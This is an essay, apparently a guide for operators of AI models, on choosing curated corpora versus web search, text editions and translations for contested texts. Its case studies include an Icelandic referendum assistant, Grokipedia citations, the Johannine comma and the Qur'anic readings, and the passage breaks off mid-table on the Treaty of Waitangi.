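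The service was not yet public, so the researchers had no questions from real users to test it with. They took speeches, fact-checks and media reports from a referendum fact-checking project, grouped them by theme and had a model write questions from them. The system answered each of the resulting 287 questions twice, once from the archive and once from the web.

Five reviewers then made 551 evaluations, covering 449 of the 574 answers. The reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, were three master's students, a doctoral student and an undergraduate, all in the social sciences with a background in European affairs. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

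The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they read (35%). Of their 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In their comments, they complained most often about partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports cited where a primary source existed. They flagged a source in 16 of the 262 archive answers (6%), always because it was outdated.

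These two percentages don't show how much safer the archive is, because the review form let reviewers flag archive articles only as "outdated", not as biased. Most flags are also one person's opinion, since two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers. The web figure is lower when counted by citation, at about 10% of 1,088 cited sources.

The archive's main weakness was coverage. This table shows the share of evaluations in which an answer passed each criterion, first for all answers and then for those that addressed the question.

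| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, addressed | Web, addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that Evrópuvefur's material did not contain enough information. These answers count as failures under the marking scheme, but Einarsson and colleagues consider such a response close to what a public service should give. The last two columns favour the archive, although they compare different sets of questions, and the archive's successes are on subjects it had covered by 2013. The researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

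Bad sources were hard to detect from an answer's prose. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as other web answers (90% compared with 93%), and the difference in how well they read was not statistically significant. But reviewers, who could see the sources, judged only 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable, compared with 81% of the others.

### Steering the search with a list

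The web-mode prompt included a list of trusted websites and an instruction to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. The researchers reran the questions with and without the list. Listed sites received 12% of citations without it and 21% with it, so about four in five citations still went elsewhere. An operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it in software, by removing other sites from the search results before they reach the model.

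Restricting an assistant to a fixed list of sources works only as well as the list does, and this list reflects some odd choices. It omits RÚV, the public broadcaster, which is Iceland's most widely used news source and the one the public rates most independent. It includes 19 EU websites, which are authoritative on EU law, but the EU has an interest in the outcome of a referendum on joining it. It also includes European Movement Ireland, a group that once campaigned for Irish membership, although the same prompt instructs the model not to rely on advocacy groups for facts.

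The deployed system never cited RÚV in its 287 web answers, while 30 of them cited Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster opposed to EU membership. In the rerun, RÚV received 50 citations and Útvarp Saga 10, both with and without the list. The rerun used the same model, questions and search tool and a nearly identical prompt, but it took place a few days later, and the researchers had changed the format in which the model reported its citations. They can't tell which of these made the difference. An operator who audits an assistant's sources therefore has to repeat the audit after even small changes to the system.

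Einarsson and colleagues concede that the reviewers may have had pro-EU leanings, which could have influenced their flags. Survey data show that the business paper Viðskiptablaðið has an audience as right-leaning as Útvarp Saga's, yet the reviewers flagged none of its citations, which appeared in 11 answers. Apparently they weren't objecting to right-wing outlets as such. But the paper's readers are also more internationalist than the general population, so this doesn't rule out a pro-EU bias.

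Another weakness of open search is that people can write pages for it to find. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it within a day. They also cite research that attributes chatbots' use of Russian disinformation sites mostly to a shortage of authoritative pages on niche questions. In a small language, many questions about a disputed referendum have few authoritative pages.

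Even so, the researchers do not recommend that a public service use only approved sources. They accept that this would make answers more reliable, but consider such editorial control uncomfortable for a public body and at odds with open access to information. Evrópuvefur is editorially independent, but the foreign ministry funds it, and the government had proposed the referendum. The researchers suggest gentler measures, which they have not tested: showing readers where material comes from, having independent experts label sources without being able to remove them, and letting users limit which sites a search may use.

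Their concern is most convincing when the list is secret or citizens have no other way to get an answer. It is a weaker reason to have no list at all, because a search company's ranking also selects what citizens see, and a public body has less control over that ranking than over its own list.

### How much to collect

An operator who decides to curate still has to decide how much to include. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, a paper on a medical system called Guide-RAG, compared six set-ups for answering questions about long COVID, which has no standard diagnostic test or evidence-based treatment. GPT-4o answered from one of the following:

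- its training alone
- one clinical guideline
- that guideline plus three systematic reviews, which are papers that gather and weigh the research on a question
- 110 works that the guideline cites
- PubMed, a database with more than 39 million biomedical citations
- a web search limited to peer-reviewed publications

A specialist wrote 20 questions, and GPT-4o also judged the answers in pairs. The guideline with three reviews won between 57.5% and 65% of its overall comparisons, counting ties as half. It even beat PubMed and the 110 references on comprehensiveness, with 60% against each, though PubMed was slightly ahead on relevance. The guideline alone beat its own references overall, which suggests that an expert summary can be more useful to a model than the studies it summarises.

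These margins are small. With 20 questions, 65% is 13 wins, and a fair coin flipped 20 times would come up heads at least that often about 13% of the time. No human graded the answers systematically. The overall comparison also leaves out web search, because the judge needed the retrieved passages, so the study doesn't show that four good documents work better than web search.

One of its examples is more persuasive than the scores. The PubMed set-up endorsed exercise training for problems with the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate, based on a review that extrapolated from other diseases. Long COVID specialists warn against this because standard exercise programmes can make symptoms worse. The four-document set-up advised tailoring any activity to the patient. A search of a huge literature can easily return a paper that matches the question but not the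 later warnings about it.

The same reasoning favours giving an assistant a good commentary on a sacred text rather than thousands of loose articles. But a summary also passes on its writers' judgement. A long COVID specialist helped choose the documents, and the expert reviewers preferred answers that agreed with long COVID specialists. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants the specialists' view. But experts on most contested texts belong to rival camps, so a small collection on such a text needs a summary from each camp.

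### What the web supplies on Islam

If nobody curates the sources, a few prominent websites can end up determining much of what an assistant retrieves. For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, published in July 2026, participants in Australia and the United Kingdom asked AI tools of their choice questions about Islam. The researchers wrote 50 questions in ten sets and based their conclusions on the five sets with complete responses.

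They list 18 platforms that the answers commonly drew on. Besides the Qur'an sites, these include Sunnah.com for hadith; IslamQA, SeekersGuidance and the Yaqeen Institute for contemporary questions; and Reddit and Wikipedia. They call this "source ecosystem centralisation" and argue that it leaves minority opinions, regional traditions and less digitised works underrepresented. The list includes no Shia seminary or hadith sites. A web search may therefore leave the same gap as a Sunni-only corpus, even though nobody chose or declared it.

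The evidence for this is weak. The paper gives no citation counts, so IslamQA might have influenced half the answers or only a few. The researchers also inferred some sources from familiar wording. On music, one clue was *lahw al-hadith* ("idle talk"), a Qur'anic phrase that critics of music often quote. Almost any text on the dispute would contain it, including books much older than the websites.

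They also asked the same question about *imaan*, or faith, on two phones. One answer cited mainly recognised educational sites and hadith collections, while the other also cited social media and discussion forums. The answers were broadly similar. This is only one example, but it illustrates a practical advantage of curation. An operator who controls the corpus can repeat a search and find out why a passage came up.

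### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, a disputed encyclopedia, has appeared in assistants' answers without any operator choosing it as a source. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its model, Grok, many of them adapted from Wikipedia.

In January 2026 The Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, Ammon News' reprint of the report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* points out that the citations came up on obscure subjects, such as the ownership of Iranian foundations, and not on heavily scrutinised ones, such as the attack on the US Capitol. The model also repeated already discredited claims about the British historian Richard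 Evans. This fits the Icelandic researchers' concern about niche questions, for which a search finds few good pages.

Grokipedia made up a small share of AI citations. The news site Storyboard18 reported that Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, had found Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, and that ChatGPT appeared to use it more than other assistants did. Another firm, Profound, put its share at 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. In March, Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (2026) counted 356,200 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems, about one for every 70 to Wikipedia. But Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much search traffic, so Grokipedia was much more prominent in AI answers than among human readers.

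Ahrefs also compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same topics and found an average cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. An assistant that finds a claim in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one independent source for it. Textual scholars discount a manuscript copied from another surviving manuscript for the same reason.

Grokipedia then stopped updating. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed since 24 April. They counted 13,002 suggested corrections waiting for a decision. In August, the SpaceX article still didn't mention the company's stock market listing in June. Many accepted edits had also been relabelled as rejected in the public log, sometimes when the new wording was still in the article.

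Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September, according to *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, Forbes and Business Insider lead the November 2026 ranking of ChatGPT's sources in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a page that Ahrefs keeps updating. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government, research and regulators' sites have been rising in ChatGPT's US citations. Southern adds that most answers to free, logged-out users involved no search, so those answers had no web sources.

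### The argument over Wikipedia's sources

Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player with the same name. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a false claim in Grokipedia that her research team had censored 22 million tweets, and an entry on vaccines and autism that gives prominence to discredited researchers. She also cites a finding that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles rely on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's.

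Musk and others who distrust Wikipedia would reject that last measure. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of mainstream media propaganda". Wikipedia's articles have to follow "reliable sources", and its volunteer editors decide which outlets qualify. They have rated CNN generally reliable and Fox News generally unreliable on politics. If the approved outlets lean left, an article can follow every rule and still lean left. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became one of its critics, wants its source blacklists abolished. And if "blacklisted" in the 22% figure means blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors, as seems likely, the figure shows only that Grokipedia doesn't follow ratings that Musk, its founder, never accepted.

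Wikipedia's defenders reply that the ratings reflect each outlet's record of errors and corrections, and that anyone can read the editors' arguments and join in. If outlets on one side make more errors, fair rules will produce lopsided ratings. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, and fact-checkers could help settle it by testing claims from many outlets without knowing which outlet made each one.

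Someone can agree that Wikipedia is biased and still reject Grokipedia as a replacement. Trinity College Dublin lists an article whose title says that Musk is right about Wikipedia's bias but that his alternative "will be the same at best". Adair criticizes Grokipedia but thinks it often adds context and balance that Wikipedia lacks. He notes that Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work.

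An operator can exclude Grokipedia for now without settling the political question. Its unreliable edit log and its error about whether Adair played professional baseball are problems regardless of politics. Excluding it doesn't make Wikipedia a neutral authority, so on contested subjects an assistant should use either encyclopedia to find sources and then cite those sources directly.

### When to use each route

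Curation suits questions that a known set of texts should answer, such as what a treaty says or what a church teaches. It is also the safer choice when a bad source would do more harm than a missing answer, or when someone has a motive to plant pages for the assistant to find. But the operator has to be able to maintain the collection. If the operator can't afford updates, the assistant should at least tell users when its sources were last reviewed.

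Web search suits recent events and subjects too broad for anyone to collect in advance. It is easier to defend when users can open the sources and judge them than when they will take the answer as the institution's own. A public body that uses it should regularly check which sources the assistant cites and which major ones it never cites, since flags on bad citations would not have revealed that RÚV was missing.

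Many services will need both a curated collection and the open web. The assistant can search the vetted collection first and turn to the web when the collection falls short. It should label material from each and keep the two visibly separate, since otherwise an unvetted page gains credibility from the vetted ones around it. In Iceland, reviewers sometimes noticed that the Evrópuvefur archive had a better article than the web page the model cited, and the researchers recommend making the archive available in web mode.

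This arrangement depends on the model detecting when the collection falls short, which models do with varying reliability. It also fails when a one-sided collection seems sufficient. For example, nothing would prompt an assistant with a Sunni corpus to search further on temporary marriage. The operator has to look for such gaps before launch by comparing the collection with its users' traditions.

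## Choosing an edition when the text survives in different forms

After choosing which works to include, an operator has to choose an edition of each. Most ancient authors' own manuscripts are lost and the surviving copies differ, so an editor has had to decide what the author wrote. An operator who downloads a file accepts all of that editor's decisions, usually without seeing them.

### How editors reconstruct a lost text

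For works that scribes copied by hand, editors mostly use the stemmatic method, named after the *stemma*, a family tree of manuscripts. The editor compares the surviving copies word by word and groups them by the errors they share. Shared correct wording doesn't show that two copies are related, since careful scribes could have preserved it independently. A distinctive mistake, though, probably happened once and then passed into later copies. The best evidence is a mistake that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately and a later scribe would be unlikely to notice and correct.

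Chiesa, in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), illustrates this with the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius. It survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L, copied between the ninth and twelfth centuries. In one speech, Augustus asks what he should say of so many and such distinguished victims, *tot ac talibus viris*. S has the correct text, but V and L both have "actibus" for "ac talibus", which makes no sense here. V and L must therefore descend from a lost copy that contained the mistake. All three manuscripts also have a form of *fama*, "fame", where Seneca wrote *Fabam*, part of the name of a low farce. So all three go back to a still earlier lost copy with that error, which editors call the archetype.

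Once the tree is drawn, the editor can work out how much weight to give each manuscript. If S and V agree against L, then L's wording is almost certainly a slip. If V and L agree against S, they count as one witness rather than two, because both only reproduce their shared ancestor. A majority of manuscripts therefore proves little by itself. Age also proves little, since a late manuscript may be a careful copy of a very early one.

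Comparing manuscripts can take the editor back only as far as the archetype, which may be centuries later than the author. Where the archetype was wrong, the editor has to guess at the original or mark the passage as beyond repair. Every copy of Seneca's satire is missing a stretch of text between chapters 7 and 8, so comparing them cannot recover it.

When two branches disagree and both readings make sense, editors often prefer the harder one, because scribes tended to simplify what they didn't understand. In *Beyond Variants*, Damon gives an example from Columella, a Roman writer on farming. In a passage on acquiring wealth honourably, one branch has *relinquendi* ("leaving") and the other has *retinendi* ("keeping"). "Leaving" is harder because the reader has to work out that Columella means leaving wealth to one's heirs, so the editor prints *relinquendi*.

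The University of Helsinki's *Lectio difficilior, lectio potior* treats the preference for harder readings as a rule of thumb at best, because modern editors often can't tell what a medieval scribe found difficult. The biblical scholar Emanuel Tov, quoted in the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Caution*, objects that scribal errors often create harder readings. An editor who applied the rule mechanically would end up printing nonsense. Operators should also be wary of leaving such choices to a language model, because a model trained to predict likely wording may well choose the easier reading, as many scribes did.

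The method depends on strong assumptions, three of which Camps and Cafiero quote: the author left no alternative versions, each scribe copied from a single source, and no two scribes made the same error independently. But scribes sometimes compared two manuscripts and took the better wording from each, which editors call contamination. Chiesa points out that a clever scribe could remove every visible error this way. The resulting copy would look like the best one but would be the worst evidence for the family tree.

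### One word in Sidonius

Damon's main example comes from a letter by Sidonius Apollinaris, a fifth-century bishop in Gaul, describing the city of Ravenna. One part of the river Po runs through the city, he writes, and another part runs alongside it. The manuscript known as F has *cetera pars*, "the rest", for this second part. All the others have *certa pars*, "a certain part". The manuscripts are related as follows, with Greek letters for lost copies:

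```
α (archetype)
├── L: certa
└── β
    ├── γ
    │   ├── T: certa
    │   └── M: certa
    └── δ
        ├── P: certa
        └── ζ
            ├── C: certa
            └── F: cetera
```

If the archetype had "cetera" and F inherited it, the scribes of β, δ and ζ must all have copied it correctly, and the scribes of L, γ, P and C must each have changed it to "certa" independently. If the archetype had "certa", only the scribe of F needs to have changed it.

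Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. If a scribe copying "cetera" had a 1 in 50 chance of writing "certa", the probability that all four would do so is (1/50)⁴, or about 1 in 6 million. If only 1 scribe in 1,000 would change "certa" to "cetera", that single change is still about 6,000 times as likely as the four identical errors. Other plausible numbers lead to the same conclusion, because the probability of four identical errors is the product of four small probabilities. F's reading is therefore probably a scribe's repair. The calculation would not hold if F's scribe had consulted a manuscript from outside this family, and Damon allows for such contact when discussing another author's text.

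André Loyen nevertheless printed "cetera" in his 1970 edition. According to Damon, this implies that Loyen thought the archetype was already wrong and that F's scribe had made the best available repair. Sidonius may well have written "cetera", but if so, the scribe recovered it by guessing. Earlier editors either printed "certa" or marked the passage as corrupt. Loyen's note records only which manuscripts have which word, so readers have to reconstruct the argument from the tree. Many digital libraries omit even the note, so an assistant using such a file would quote "cetera" without any sign of doubt.

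### What an edition should represent

Editors who use the stemmatic method aim to get as close as possible to what the author wrote. Other editors have defined that aim differently or rejected it, and their disagreements affect which edition suits an assistant.

In English literature, the argument began with the copy-text, the early version that an editor uses as a base. Some editors followed it everywhere except where it was obviously wrong. In 1950, W. W. Greg argued that it should generally govern only details such as spelling and punctuation, and that editors should judge the words case by case. The Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's *copy-text* reproduces his complaint that a "tyranny of the copy-text" had damaged much of the previous generation's best work. Another extract in the Lexicon shows that he wanted editors to choose the word the author most probably wrote, whether or not they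 liked it.

Fredson Bowers and G. Thomas Tanselle developed this into a programme for recovering the author's intentions. It can combine several sources into a text that nobody had read before. Van Mierlo reports that Tanselle defends this by arguing that all historians reconstruct the past from incomplete evidence. Critics reply that editors have access only to documents, and that authors change their minds. Coleridge left 18 versions of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*. Theodore Dreiser's wife and a friend cut his novel *Sister Carrie* before a publisher saw it, and the publisher then demanded further changes. Dreiser's manuscript therefore differs greatly from the first edition of 1900, and an editor could choose either as "the text".

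An operator who wants the author's intended text needs one carefully edited version of each work, and the assistant should cite the editor as well as the author. This approach is reasonable for a novel whose drafts survive. It is less helpful for a scripture that many people wrote and revised, because there may be no single author whose intention could determine the correct wording.

The French medievalist Joseph Bédier lost confidence in reconstruction while editing a short poem, the *Lai de l'ombre*. In 1890 he published it with a two-branched family tree of its manuscripts, and his former teacher proposed a tree with three branches. Bédier later noticed that nearly all published trees had two. An editor with three branches must accept whatever two of them agree on, but an editor with only two is free to choose between them when they differ. Bédier concluded that editors were unconsciously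 drawing the trees that left them in control. He recommended printing one good manuscript and correcting only its glaring errors, so that readers would at least have a text that medieval readers had used.

Palumbo, in *Criticism and Controversy* (2020), accepts that the upper branches of a tree are often uncertain, but argues that this is no reason to stop looking for the most probable text, since a critical edition is a working hypothesis that a later editor can improve. Palumbo also notes that Bédier relied on a two-branched tree for his own edition of the *Chanson de Roland*. Some of Bédier's followers stretched "good manuscript" to mean one that was complete, old, legible or merely easy to obtain. Operators can easily make the same mistake when choosing files.

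A corpus built on Bédier's principle would hold transcriptions of particular manuscripts. Anyone could check a quotation against a photograph of the manuscript, but the assistant would also repeat the scribe's mistakes. The principle suits laws and treaties better than poems, because the enacted or signed document normally has legal force, errors included, until someone formally corrects it. American historians developed a similar practice for letters and state papers. *A Guide to Documentary Editing* describes the goal of this practice as preserving the details of a surviving source, instead of supplying the words of a lost one.

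Jerome McGann and D. F. McKenzie questioned the focus on the author altogether. They argued that publishers and printers help to make a work, and that its physical form affects what readers take it to mean. McGann's example is "Fare Thee Well!", Byron's poem about his separation from his wife, which he had printed privately for friends. A newspaper then published it without permission, next to an attack on him for airing his private affairs, and the same words now damaged him. Van Mierlo suggests that the surrounding article could explain this, rather than the poem's physical form. Tanselle made the more basic objection that reproducing each version as it stands abandons the editor's job.

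On this view, a corpus should include several dated versions, each with its title page, preface and notes. A historian asking how readers in 1816 encountered Byron's poem would need this material. The operator would still have to pick a default version for users who only want a line quoted.

Many religious communities want the text they have long read aloud, taught and prayed from. Gabler's *Beyond Author-Centricity in Scholarly Editing* connects the idea of a received text with the move from manuscripts to print, when people began to treat particular texts, as well as works, as canonical. An assistant that explains a community's worship or teaching needs this text, even where historians think some of its wording is late. Otherwise it will discuss words that aren't in its users' books. But long use can't show that an author wrote the words, even though it is easily taken as proof.

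### The three heavenly witnesses

In the King James Version, 1 John 5:7 names three heavenly witnesses, the Father, the Word and the Holy Ghost, and adds that "these three are one". This verse is the most explicit statement of the Trinity in the New Testament. Modern critical editions leave out everything from "in heaven" in verse 7 to "in earth" in verse 8, so only the Spirit, the water and the blood remain as witnesses. Scholars call the disputed words the Johannine comma, from an old sense of "comma" meaning a clause.

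McDonald (2011), in *Raising the ghost of Arius*, reports that none of the earliest Greek manuscripts have the words. They first appear in surviving Latin Bibles in the seventh century, with varying wording, and become common only in the ninth. Erasmus left them out of his Greek New Testament in 1516 because no Greek manuscript he consulted had them, and critics in England and Spain attacked him for it. He added them to his third edition in 1522 on the authority of a recent Greek manuscript, now numbered 61. His text, with the later editions of Robert Estienne and Theodore Beza, became the *textus receptus*, or received text.

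The blog Evangelical Textual Criticism (2020) examined all ten Greek manuscripts known to contain some form of the words. About 500 others lack them.

| Manuscript | Date of manuscript | Where and when the words were added |
|---|---|---|
| 629 | 1362–63 | In the original text |
| 61 | About 1495–1521 | In the original text |
| 429 | 14th century | Margin, after 1522 |
| 918 | Probably 1573–78 | In the original text |
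| 2473 | 1634 | In the original text |
| 2318 | 18th century | In the original text |
| 177 | 11th century | Margin, 1785 |
| 221 | 10th century | Margin, probably after about 1850 |
| 88 | 12th century | Margin, later, date unknown |
| 636 | 15th century | Margin, apparently later, date unknown |

The earliest Greek example of the verse is in manuscript 629, which has Latin and Greek in parallel columns. Its Greek leaves out expected definite articles, and because Latin has no articles, this looks like a translation from the Latin. A database that listed only the manuscripts' dates would wrongly put the earliest Greek evidence in the tenth century, the date of manuscript 221, which a library catalogue printed in 1854 still described as lacking the verse.

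The reasoning about Sidonius also applies here. In at least this part of the New Testament, manuscript 61 is a copy of a manuscript that lacks the words. Manuscripts 429 and 918 each belong to a family in which no other manuscript has the words, and their wording of the passage matches Erasmus's third edition exactly. It is much more likely that a few people added the words from Latin Bibles or printed books than that scribes all over the Greek-speaking world dropped them.

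Defenders of the verse mostly argue from faith in God's preservation of scripture. Nesher Christian Resources' *Traditional Text Pamphlets* argues that God promised to preserve his words in the church, that Christians have received this verse as genuine, and that believers may therefore trust it. The Trinitarian Bible Society's *Why 1 John 5.7-8 is in the Bible* points to its presence in Bibles for centuries before 1900. Young Textless Reformed's *1 John 5:7 and Unbelief* adds that because editors can't prove their reconstructions match the original, believers should defend the text they already have.

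The point about reconstruction is partly right, and textual scholars say the same of the archetype. But it also applies to the received text, which Erasmus and his successors based on a few fairly late manuscripts. Even *1 John 5:7*, a page on Textus Receptus, a website devoted to the received text, acknowledges that the words are missing from the "Majority Text", which follows the bulk of Greek manuscripts. The argument from long use also depends on whose use counts, because Western Christians read the words in Latin for centuries while Greek manuscripts generally lacked them.

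"The received text" also varies between editions. Erasmus first included the words in his third edition. CBTSeminary compared 30 editions in this tradition and presents their variants at this verse as a critical edition would. An operator who promises a church "the received text" therefore has to name an edition and a year.

The doctrine of the Trinity doesn't depend on the verse. Church councils defined the equality of Father and Son in 325 and 381, long before the words appear in any surviving Bible manuscript. Not everyone who accepts the words takes them as proof of the Trinity. Evangelical Textual Criticism notes that Oneness Pentecostals, who reject the doctrine, cite "these three are one" in support of their own view.

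For a general audience, an assistant should use a modern critical edition and be able to explain the longer reading when asked. An assistant for a church that reads the King James Version can reasonably quote the longer verse as that church's scripture. But if a user asks whether John wrote it, the assistant should say that the Greek evidence is strongly against it, whichever text the church reads in worship.

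### Several accepted readings of the Qur'an

Early copies of the Qur'an served largely as memory aids for people who recited it. These copies recorded mainly consonants, with few marks to show vowels or distinguish similar letters. Muslim scholars came to accept several ways of reading this text, called the canonical readings or *qira'at*. Each is named after an early reader and a person who passed the reading on, so "Hafs from Asim" is Asim's reading as Hafs transmitted it.

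Most of the differences are small, but some affect the meaning. In the opening chapter, God is "master" of the Day of Judgement in Hafs and "king" in Warsh, another widely used reading. In chapter 2, a verse on making up for missed fasts refers to feeding "a poor person" in Hafs and "poor people" in Warsh. Jurists can reconcile the two by requiring one person's food for each missed day. But an assistant that has only Hafs might base an argument on the singular without accounting for the plural.

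An editor's usual question of which reading is original and which is a mistake doesn't fit what the community believes here. *A Computational System to Handle the Orthographic Layer of Tajwīd* (González Martínez, 2025) mentions a report that the Prophet himself recited the same passage in different ways. Historians can still investigate how the readings arose, but an assistant that described Warsh as a corruption of Hafs, or the other way round, would misrepresent mainstream Muslim teaching.

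Much of the present dominance of the Hafs reading comes from an edition printed in Cairo in 1923–24 under the supervision of Al-Azhar. Its editors worked from the oral tradition and the scholarly literature on the readings, not from early manuscripts. The Warsh reading is still common in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and the Abu Amr reading is used in Sudan and parts of Yemen.

The Cairo edition then became the basis of the usual digital text. A second edition appeared in 1952, and the King Fahd Complex in Medina based its 1985 edition on it. According to one scholar whom González Martínez cites, the Medina text copies Cairo's in all but two letters. Two digital projects used the Medina edition: Tanzil, which began in 2007, and a version that the Dutch company DecoType made for the government of Oman, online since 2017. An operator who checks Tanzil against the Omani text may catch encoding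 mistakes, but their agreement is not evidence about the other readings, because both texts derive from the Cairo edition.

González Martínez chose DecoType's text because Tanzil's lacks some characters that represent rules of recitation. Their absence would rarely affect an answer about what a verse means, but it could affect an assistant that teaches people to recite.

Hafs is a sensible default for an international assistant because most Muslims use it. A service for Moroccans has good reason to use Warsh instead, because quotations and verse numbers from Hafs may differ from those in the copy a user has at home. For instance, the "master" or "king" verse is the fourth verse of the first chapter in most Hafs editions and the third in most Warsh editions. A quotation checker that compares quotations only with Hafs could also reject a correct Warsh quotation. Whichever reading the assistant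 uses, it should name the reading and the edition, because "the Arabic text" is too vague.

### Copyright and convenience

Operators often choose an edition because they can legally copy it. In the United States, anything published before 1931 is now out of copyright, so older editions are the cheapest to use. For Sidonius, a corpus of nineteenth-century editions would give "certa" or a mark of corruption but omit Loyen's "cetera", which comes from an edition that is probably still protected. The choice between readings would then depend on publication date.

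Some works have free editions that are also good. The King James Version, which is free to copy in most countries, includes the disputed words in 1 John. The American Standard Version of 1901 omits them and is also free, as is the SBL Greek New Testament, a modern scholarly edition with an open licence. Cost alone is therefore not a good reason for an operator to choose the King James Version.

Courts have disagreed about whether an editor can own a reconstructed text. Editors claim to restore someone else's words, so it is awkward for them to claim those words as their own creation. In 2000 Israel's Supreme Court upheld a scholar's copyright in his reconstruction of a fragmentary Dead Sea Scroll. In 2014 a Paris court refused to protect medieval texts that scholars had established, considered apart from their introductions and notes. An operator who wants to use a recent critical edition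 should therefore get permission or legal advice for the countries where the assistant will run.

Licences can restrict old texts too. González Martínez describes Tanzil's text as freely available for non-commercial purposes, so a company that plans to charge for an assistant should check the current terms before building on it. A religious charity might be able to use the same file without difficulty. The two services could then use different digital texts because of licensing rather than scholarship or belief.

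Convenience has a similar effect, because a plain text file is easier to load than a scanned book with three layers of notes. Commercial publishers also sometimes issue a scholarly text for students without the editor's notes. A file may have passed through several websites that each corrected a few words or removed the title page, so it may no longer match any printed edition. The operator can detect this by comparing a sample of pages, including some disputed passages, with a scan of the edition the file supposedly reproduces.

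### Questions to answer before fixing an edition

An operator should be able to answer these questions in writing for each contested work:

- Do users mainly want to know what the author wrote, what a particular document contains, or what their community reads? If they want more than one of these, which will the assistant quote by default?
- Who edited the text, from which sources, and in what year? "Public domain Bible" and "standard Arabic text" are not answers.
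- Did anyone change the file after the edition appeared, for example by modernising spellings or removing brackets?
- Which passages differ from the editions that users own, and do any of them affect doctrine, law or practice? A specialist from each affected community should help to draw up this list, because an outsider may not recognise a one-word difference that matters.
- Does the numbering of verses, chapters or clauses match what users will cite?
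- If the corpus holds several editions, do any of them copy one another?
- Would the operator still choose this edition if every alternative were free and equally easy to download? If not, what would the better one cost?
- Who can approve a change of edition, and how will users find out that the wording has changed?

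## Choosing translations

Most people who ask an assistant about the Bible or the Qur'an can't read Hebrew, Greek or Arabic, so they depend on a translation, however carefully the operator chose the edition. A translator has to settle points that the original leaves open. An operator who loads only one translation therefore takes a side in any dispute over those points, perhaps without knowing that the dispute exists.

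### "Virgin" or "young woman"

In Isaiah 7, the prophet promises Ahaz, an eighth-century BC king of Judah, that God will soon remove two kings who threaten him. The sign of this promise is the birth of a child. The King James Version has "a virgin shall conceive, and bear a son", but the Revised Standard Version (RSV) of 1952 replaces "a virgin" with "a young woman". The Gospel of Matthew quotes this verse as a prophecy of Jesus's birth, so many Christians saw the change as an attack on the virgin birth, and one pastor in North Carolina burned the page.

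The Hebrew word, *almah*, means a young woman old enough to have children. It occurs only nine times in the Hebrew Bible, and most scholars think it describes her age, not her sexual experience. The more usual Hebrew word for a virgin, *betulah*, appears elsewhere in Isaiah. Defenders of "virgin" answer that people would have assumed an unmarried young woman was a virgin, and that Genesis 24 uses both words for Rebekah before her marriage.

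Their best evidence is the Septuagint, the Greek translation of the Hebrew scriptures that Jews made before Christianity existed, so the translators had no Christian doctrine to defend. It uses *parthenos*, which normally means "virgin", and Matthew follows it. But the Septuagint also calls Dinah a *parthenos* just after a man has raped her (Genesis 34:3), so the word was not always used strictly. Even if the word does mean "virgin" here, the verse doesn't require a miracle, because a woman who is a virgin now may later conceive in the ordinary way.

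Translators also have to decide whether the woman in Isaiah 7:14 is already pregnant. The Hebrew uses an adjective, "pregnant", without a verb to show the tense. The King James has "shall conceive", while the New Revised Standard Version of 1989 has "is with child", which makes it harder to describe her as a virgin.

"Young woman" is closer to the Hebrew and doesn't rule out virginity, though a reader who grew up with "virgin" may well take it as a denial. "Maiden" would keep more of the ambiguity, but it now sounds archaic.

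Orthodox churches traditionally read the Greek Septuagint as their Old Testament, so for them "virgin" in Isaiah 7:14 accurately translates their scripture, whatever Isaiah meant. An assistant for an Orthodox church needs a translation of the Septuagint, because even an excellent translation from the Hebrew would be based on a different text.

### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Representatives of the British Crown and about 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and it is now a founding document of New Zealand's government. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward had translated an English draft into Māori. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet publishes both texts and an English translation of the Māori text by the scholar Sir Hugh Kawharu.

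| Subject | English text | Māori text | Kawharu's translation of the Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs give (Article 1) | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | *te Kawanatanga katoa* | "the complete government" |
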